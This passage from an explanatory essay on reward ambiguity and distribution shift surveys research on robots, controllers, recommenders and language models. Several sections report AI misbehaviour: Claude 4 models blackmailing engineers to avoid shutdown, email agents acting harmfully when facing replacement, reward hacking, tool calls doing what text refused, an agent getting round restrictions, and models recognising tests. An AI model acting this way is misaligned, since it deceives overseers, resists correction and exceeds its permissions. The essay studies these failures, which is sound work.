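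The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Christiano's post splits the problem of making AI systems do what people want into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. He proposes working on the low-stakes part first, without claiming that the world is low-stakes. The disagreement is over how far people can keep ρ small as systems become more capable. Yudkowsky thinks that safe weak systems won't solve the problem, because someone else will soon build a dangerous one. That is a forecast about AI developers and the abilities of future systems, which no theorem about rewards can confirm or refute.

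### Asking before acting

Some formal work falls between these positions by letting the agent ask for help before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor a limited number of times. The agent's score in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it has to maximise the product of these scores. Repeated small risks lower a product far more than an average. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each round has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

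The first result is that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a family that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, there is an algorithm whose rate of questions and shortfall both approach zero over time.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to environments where some actions can't be reversed and the agent also has to earn reward. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Over time, it asks for help on a shrinking share of its decisions, though the total number of requests may keep growing.

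Having the agent ask a mentor is better suited to reward ambiguity than a rule that corrects the agent afterwards. The robot that has never seen a power cut doesn't need the right reward for a half-baked cake if it can recognise that the situation is new and ask. But this works only if somebody knows the answer. The mentor in these results can say what to do in any situation the agent brings up, whereas Yudkowsky worries about systems whose options people can't evaluate. The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations, and two situations can look alike to it but differ in a feature the person cares about.

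### When tasks never settle

The bounds on mistakes apply to learners that eventually have little left to learn. *Continual reinforcement learning* studies problems in which the best agents never stop learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that much real deployment is like this, because the world changes both in response to the agent and on its own, new goals arise, and situations come up that nobody has met before. They accept that a fixed policy is enough for some jobs. A program that has solved draughts gains nothing by learning further.

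They also describe a system that already works this way, Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrain it on whether programmers accept its suggestions, with only 1.5 to 2 hours between releasing a version and collecting the data for the next one. After retraining, it showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. This is close to the low-stakes setting, because a bad suggestion wastes only a moment of a programmer's time and the delay k is short.

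Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems that receive a trustworthy reward signal after deployment, and they count acceptance rates as reliable feedback. Reward ambiguity makes that less certain, because a programmer may accept a suggestion for being correct or for looking correct. Both explanations predict the same acceptances as long as programmers spot every fault. If suggestions become too complicated to check at a glance, the predictions differ, and further training on acceptances favours code that looks correct. Continual learning can keep an agent up to date with a changing world, but it can't by itself show that the reward signal measures the wrong thing.

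The safety objection that Behdin and colleagues take most seriously is that developers can thoroughly test a fixed policy before release, but not one that keeps changing. They reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, the fixed policy eventually fails, while the one that keeps learning copes. That answers the objection for rust, where the goal stays the same and the agent can measure its success.

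Learning in a changing environment can lead to unsafe behaviour and forgetting even when the reward is known exactly. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot with a speed limit, and removed or restored one of its legs every million steps. They told the learning algorithms when each change happened. An ordinary algorithm broke the speed limit often, scoring 7,368 on a measure of violations. Constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm designed for safety, reduced the score to 496 but forgot much more about earlier versions of the body. Their own combined method reduced the score to 393 and forgot less than constrained policy optimisation, but the robot earned less reward than with the ordinary algorithm.

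In another test, a robot arm had to do everyday tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. When the task changed from turning a tap to pressing a button, the arm trained with constrained policy optimisation violated the safety rule more often, although the rule hadn't changed. Violations rose again when the button task returned. The combined method avoided these increases, but it succeeded at only 14 per cent of the tasks, compared with 85 per cent for constrained policy optimisation.

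These violations matter for the low-stakes argument, which allows a period of bad behaviour after each change. If the number of changes is limited, those periods add a negligible amount to the average loss over a long deployment. If a change comes every month and the agent never gets faster at adapting, it loses as much in the tenth year as in the first. The average loss then settles at a level that depends on how often the world changes and how much is lost during each adjustment.

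Forgetting also undermines the mistake bound. In the ellipsoid method, the number of mistakes is finite because every correction shrinks the ellipsoid and nothing enlarges it. A neural network that learns a new task may lose skills or caution it learned from an old one, and the person then has to correct the same mistake again. Protecting the old skills too strongly makes the network gradually lose its ability to learn new ones.

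Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, list ten properties they want in an agent that learns throughout one long life. These include keeping old skills while learning new ones, working within fixed limits on memory and computing power, and weighing risks and delays. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent showed all ten. Most experiments also make the problem easier by resetting the environment between attempts or telling the agent when the task has changed. Meinert and colleagues point out that a reset can restore used-up resources and undo earlier damage, so an agent that does well in such experiments may never have had to deal with the lasting effects of its mistakes.

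## Does any realistic deployment avoid change?

Games come closest to avoiding change. A chess program plays every match under the rules it trained on and from the same starting position. In most other deployments something eventually changes, but the change is harmless if the same behaviour is still best under every reward that fits the evidence.

When an agent fails in new conditions, an ambiguous reward is only one possible cause. The reward may have been wrong, so that it misjudges behaviour even in the training conditions. Or the agent may be unable to do the new task, and would fail even with the correct reward. Ambiguity is the cause only if the reward fitted the training evidence and another reward that fitted it equally well would have led to better behaviour in the new conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws part of this distinction. It illustrates a wrongly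 specified goal with an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. It illustrates a wrongly generalised goal with CoinRun, where the reward was right but the agent learned to run to the coin's usual place. Much of the evidence about deployed systems also concerns the goal a trained agent has learned, because researchers can observe an agent's behaviour more easily than they can inspect a reward.

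### Games and simulators

When a chess program is deployed, only the opponent changes, and the opponent's replies count as part of the dynamics. An unfamiliar style of play may beat the program, but it can't make the reward misleading, because a win is worth 1 against any opponent. A reward inferred from a master's games could be misleading, though. The games might fit a reward for capturing queens just as well as a reward for winning, and the two would favor different moves when an opponent offers a queen as bait.

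Agents can also fail when the reward is known and nothing changes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, a 2026 study of language models in small grid worlds, includes a task in which the agent has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. The agent loses a point for every step, and the attempt ends when it reaches either the goal or the water. The study reports that the smaller models mistook water for the goal. A model that enters the water after 5 steps loses 5 points and one that wanders for 50 steps loses 50, so training reinforced entering the water. One run of a model with 14 billion parameters found the goal and scored about +45. The reward was not ambiguous, since the trainers set it themselves. The models had not learned to find the goal, and the reward made this worse by scoring a quick entry into the water above long wandering.

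New rules are harder to handle than a new opponent. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that did well on planning puzzles from its training domains but produced no valid plans on 500 puzzles from two new domains. Its plans had correct syntax and mostly legal actions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. A program can check whether a plan reaches its goal, so a different reading of the reward would not have made these plans valid. The failure was one of capability, and the result covers only one small model.

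### Industrial and control processes

A factory can hold conditions nearly constant, but machines wear out, suppliers change and staff come and go. Suppose the operator of a bakery oven keeps the thermometer at 200 degrees and the bread comes out well. The operator's demonstrations fit both a reward for a reading of 200 and a reward for well-baked bread.

If the heating element weakens and the oven takes twice as long to warm up, switching it on earlier is best under both rewards. If the thermometer starts to read 10 degrees too high, the best action depends on the reward. A controller rewarded for a reading of 200 bakes at 190, while one rewarded for good bread raises the reading to 210. The best action also depends on the reward if a new flour bakes best at 220 degrees.

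Suppose each loaf loses value equal to 0.01 times the square of the temperature error in degrees. The loss is then 0.04 for an error of 2 degrees, 1 for 10 degrees, and 4 for the 20-degree error with the new flour. A thermometer usually drifts slowly, so a bakery that inspects its bread can notice a small loss before it becomes a large one and recalibrate to restore the old conditions. The flour, however, changes in a single delivery. An operator who sees pale loaves and bakes them longer can also hide the thermometer's fault, until a new operator trusts the controller and doesn't check the loaves.

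Controllers can fail on new tasks even when no reward is learned. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares learners that copy a safe teacher with learners that copy an unsafe one. The tests used a mathematical control system subject to disturbances, a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent that worked with customer records. Learners found both teachers about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but had much more trouble applying the safe teacher's behaviour to new ones. A reckless quadcopter can fly straight to a new destination, but a safe one needs a route that depends on where the hazards are. The paper attributes the difficulty to this complicated dependence, and concludes that more training on the same few tasks may not be enough to fix it.

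### Robots in new places

A robot that moves from a simulator to a kitchen, or from one kitchen to another, meets new layouts, objects and camera angles. Such a move can be harmless in one direction but not the other. Larian and colleagues describe two grid layouts where every reward that fits unlimited feedback from layout 1 also fits the feedback from layout 2, but not the reverse. A robot taught in layout 1 can therefore move safely to layout 2, but one taught in layout 2 may fail in layout 1. They found the same dependence on layout in 200 randomly generated layouts.

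Even when everyone agrees on the task, a reward model may misjudge attempts at it in a new setting. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models that rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5 based on a video of its attempt. The preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro was off by an average of 0.37 points on one set of pick-and-place videos, but by 1.49 on a set in which the robot moved objects without grasping them. OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by 0.31 on one set and 0.81 overall. The instructions were clear, so these errors seem to come more from misreading the videos than from ambiguous goals.

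When a robot encounters new objects, it has to work out what the person originally wanted. If someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, the demonstration fits both a reward for packing paintbrushes and a reward for packing art supplies. When the next class needs modelling clay, only the second reward favours packing it. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to choose between such interpretations of a demonstration.

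1. The language model compares demonstrations with examples of behaviour that the person did not prefer, and writes a short description of the intent, such as "pack art supplies".
2. For each new object, the language model judges whether it matters under that intent. If so, the method treats it as the training object with the same role, so the clay counts as a paintbrush. Otherwise the object counts as a distraction.
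3. The robot scores possible movements with its original reward, which stays unchanged.

The simulated tests of GIFT covered four tabletop tasks: carrying a mug away from things that water would damage, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. The test scenes used objects that were not in the training scenes, from a collection of more than 50. For each scene, the methods had to predict which of two movements the person would prefer, over 250 pairs and three random seeds. GIFT's success rate was 20 per cent above that of the next-best method for the backpack and the drawer, and 7 per cent above for the mug and the spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking the language model without telling it the intent. Matching by appearance confused a paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching by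 wording confused it with a toothbrush.

Two of the tasks were repeated with a real Franka robot arm, using intents inferred from demonstrations on that arm. GIFT gave high scores to packing the clay and storing a phone, and low scores to the distractions. This test compared scores for movements the arm could carry out, and did not measure how often the arm finished the job.

GIFT deals with ambiguity by adding the language model's common sense to the demonstrations, which helps when the person's intent is a common one. But a metal paintbrush, a wooden pencil and a screwdriver can be sorted by whether they are art supplies or by whether they are metal, and a robot that guesses art supplies will poorly serve someone who wants the metal objects. The researchers note that the language model may describe an intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that the method doesn't yet hold back when its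 guess is uncertain. They also supplied written descriptions of the objects, which a robot in a real home would have to work out from its cameras.

### Recommender systems

A recommender system gets new content every day, and its users' interests change even when it doesn't influence them. Suppose a reader clicks on every football story, and every football story so far has been short. Either a taste for football or a taste for short articles would explain the clicks. More short football stories won't show which explanation is right, but a choice between a long football story and a short recipe will. The system then learns from the reader's next click, though the reader sees one dull recommendation.

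Other ambiguities remain no matter how many clicks we collect, as with code suggestions that only look correct. A reader may click because an article is worthwhile or because the headline is hard to resist, and asking readers in a survey whether they were glad they read it could show which reason applied.

### Language models and new prompts

People send chat assistants prompts that no trainer wrote, and their requests change from week to week. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured the effect using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They cut off real conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. An automatic grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the results as forecasts and compared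 them with real conversations after the release.

Two replays of GPT-5.4 separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of an unrealistic test. Replaying it on its own users' conversations should reproduce the real rates of misbehaviour, so any gap must come from differences between the test set-up and the product. Replaying it on conversations with GPT-5.2 shows how much error the change in prompts adds. The worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, mainly because the set-up did not match the product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

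Forecasts made by replaying older conversations, from the public WildChat collection of 2023 and 2024, were still informative. They were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent conversations. Rates also changed within the lifetime of a single model, often by more than they changed between one model and the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. New prompts therefore changed behaviour, but usually by a modest amount.

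The behaviour behind the worst forecast was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers class it as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its training reward, so the problem here is a wrong reward rather than an ambiguous one.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) directly measured how accurate a reward remained as a small language model's answers changed during training. The model was trained on this reward, which was a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. In each run, the researchers checked 25,600 answers against an answer key that the judge had not seen. The judge's probabilities differed from the true success rates by an average of 0.074, about half the 0.141 of a standard judge. Through all 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points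 below the true accuracy, so training did not lead the model to answers that the judge systematically overrated. This is good evidence that the shift was harmless, but only for a short training run on questions with checkable answers.

Differences between people can be harder to handle than changes from month to month. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles to each prompt and tested whether reward models could pick the one that suited a particular user's preferences. The best of 24 models was right 49.27 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The score alone doesn't show whether a model learned what most people like, which is the wrong reward for an unusual user, or understood the preference but misjudged the responses.

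### One set of data, two sets of values

A simple experiment shows ambiguity more clearly. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on identical conversations that expressed preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or no general value at all. One copy had first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. These documents determined which value each copy applied beyond cheese. The first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

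Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a mathematical picture of how earlier tendencies can decide. They treat a model as a mixture of characters. Character i appears with probability wᵢ and earns an average reward of rᵢ in training. Let wᵢ be proportional to exp(ηᵢ), and let training adjust each ηᵢ to raise the overall average reward r̄. Then ηᵢ changes at the rate

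wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Training removes characters that earn less than the best one. If characters 1 and 2 tie for the highest reward, r, then log(w₁/w₂) changes at the rate (w₁ − w₂)(r − r̄). This rate is positive if character 1 was already more common, so training widens its lead even though the training reward doesn't favour it. The two characters may behave very differently outside the training tasks.

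The researchers then built a model of this kind. One character, Alice, answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and another, Bob, did the opposite. After reinforcement learning on A alone, accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent and accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Because the researchers planted this weakness, the experiment shows that training can cause such a failure, but not how often it does.

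### New tools and longer tasks

Giving a model new tools changes what it can do and can separate goals that coincide in conversation. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request has also avoided the harm, so training on chat can't distinguish a reward for refusing from a reward for avoiding harm. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares identical requests with and without tools. Requests that the model refused completely in text-only chat led to substantially more violations once it had tools. Sometimes the model refused in its text while making a tool call that did the forbidden thing.

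Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether safety training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake, other training had generalised badly, or safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The safety training was nearly all chat without tools, and they think the models reverted to expectations learned from earlier training text, which includes stories about badly behaved AI.

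The learned reward was unreliable there too. The researchers filtered training examples with a judge that looked specifically for the bad behaviour, and separately with the preference model, the reward model that Anthropic trains on comparisons. Training on the judge's selection reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, and the preference model's selection did even worse. The researchers believe that the preference model was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in these situations. Adding tool descriptions to the old chat tasks, where the tools were of no use, substantially reduced the misbehaviour.

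Longer tasks also make deployment differ from training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one kept trying and sometimes got round it. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access. An agent that gives up at every obstacle behaves much the same whether its goal is to finish the task or to finish it within the rules, and persistence can reveal which goal it has. But part of the problem was capability, because the models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training that improved their memory kept them within bounds for longer.

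### Models that recognise a test

The move from a safety test to real use is also a shift. If a model can tell testing from real use, test results can't show whether it behaves well only when tested. Williams and colleagues found that a detector built from GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Most tests were recognisable from exam-style questions and other obvious cues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six open-weight models represent the difference internally. A simple classifier that read their internal activity scored above 0.7 at telling test prompts from deployment prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

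Models often behave much the same when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in compliance between the two settings. It also cites evidence that models' behaviour changes little when their reasoning mentions a test. A shift that many models can detect may therefore be distinguishing for only a few of them.

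Developers can at least check whether their tests stand out to a model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, a language model, mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in the evaluation of attempts to bypass safeguards. Beam's developers add that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Does deployment always shift?

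Deployment almost always differs from training in some way, since even a bakery's thermometer drifts. The ChatGPT results support the view that most differences leave the competing rewards in agreement, or at least lead to similar behaviour. But those results cover fairly common misbehaviour. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a replay of 1 million, and it would happen about 100 times in a billion deployed conversations.

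Williams and colleagues also warn that their results provide little evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. Most new prompts are requests for familiar things, whereas a new tool lets the model take actions that nobody has rated. So the number of past changes that were harmless is a poor guide to whether the next one will be, especially if the agent can seek out the situations in which its reward is wrong.

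Another reply is that developers can train on data from deployment, which makes training more like deployment. OpenAI did this indirectly when it turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests, and it reports that improving the model on those tests made it safer in use. Like the argument about low stakes, this reply is weaker when a mistake is permanent.

Fresh data can also fix a model's behavior only in the situations the data contains. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model with tasks dated from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 tasks improved its performance on them, but it still did poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those but not on 2027 tasks. A developer who retrained this model every year would see the problem disappear and then return with the next year's tasks. Again, the researchers designed the model to behave this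 way.

Anthropic's experience with a production model supports the same conclusion. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test reduced misbehaviour on that test but didn't improve results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without those scenarios.

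Broader training worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. In the test, the model itself faces the dilemma and has tools. Yet 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

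Li and colleagues got a similar benefit from documents that explain the intended principles. They trained two models on such documents and then on ordinary single-turn conversations. When they tested the models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning but no documents lowered the rate only to 48 and 14 per cent. With far more conversations, the method without documents did as well on one of the models. Both results suggest that a developer who can't collect data from every future situation can still narrow the ambiguity by teaching the reasons behind the examples.

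### How to check a particular shift

The most direct check is to take several rewards that fit the training evidence and compare the choices they lead to under the deployment conditions. Suppose an expert passed up toast worth 6 to bake a cake in an oven that takes three steps. Cake rewards of 8.5, 10 and 15 all fit that choice. For each reward, the table shows the cake's discounted value in three other ovens and the resulting choice.

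| New oven | Cake worth 8.5 | Cake worth 10 | Cake worth 15 | Largest loss from using the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 6.89, bake | 8.10, bake | 12.15, bake | 0 |
| 4 steps | 5.58, toast | 6.56, bake | 9.84, bake | 3.84 |
| 5 steps | 5.02, toast | 5.90, toast | 8.86, bake | 2.86 |

The faster oven is harmless for these rewards, although they assign the cake very different values. In the four-step oven, a robot that learned a value of 8.5 for the cake makes toast and loses 3.84 if the cake is really worth 15. The loss column matters more than the number of disagreements, because ranking two nearly equal options differently causes little loss.

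For language models, a developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten with identical settings and found that they gave widely varying scores to the same response. Varying scores alone don't prove a harmful disagreement, because comparisons never fix the absolute level of the scores for a prompt. A more useful test is to compare the responses that each reward model ranks highest on prompts from real use.

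Banerjee and colleagues also use disagreement during training, keeping the trained model closer to its earlier version wherever the reward models disagree more. Unlike the ordinary penalty in the lever example, this one is stricter about doubtful gains. In a small simulation with three possible responses, optimising the estimated rewards directly had a 39 per cent chance of doing worse than choosing at random, and taking the uncertainty into account reduced that to 0.15 per cent. Their theory assumes that each score is the true reward plus independent random error. If all ten reward models wrongly favour long answers, they will agree, and the method will not detect the error.

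The candidate rewards should differ in more than their random starting points. One could reward outcomes and another actions. For a robot, the candidates could be different descriptions of the person's intent, such as "art supplies" and "metal objects". Amin, Dennler and Bobu suggest asking the user more questions when the intent is uncertain, and a new object on which the candidates disagree is a good one to ask about. Agreement among the candidates is not reassuring if none of them is close to what the person wants.

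The check also needs the right situations. Williams and colleagues' replays provide realistic prompts, but for an agent with tools, the results of its actions must be realistic too. They had a language model simulate the tools in coding tasks. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool calls and read-only network services, another model picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent. Such replays show a developer what a new agent would do without letting it act on live systems. The developer should run agents optimised for each candidate reward, since an agent may reach situations that no earlier agent did.

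Even if the candidates agree on all of 100,000 randomly chosen prompts, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 prompts of the same kind. The result doesn't cover next year's prompts or a new tool. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring after release for changes in the score distribution, disagreement between independent checkers, and responses that score unusually high but do poorly on independent validation.
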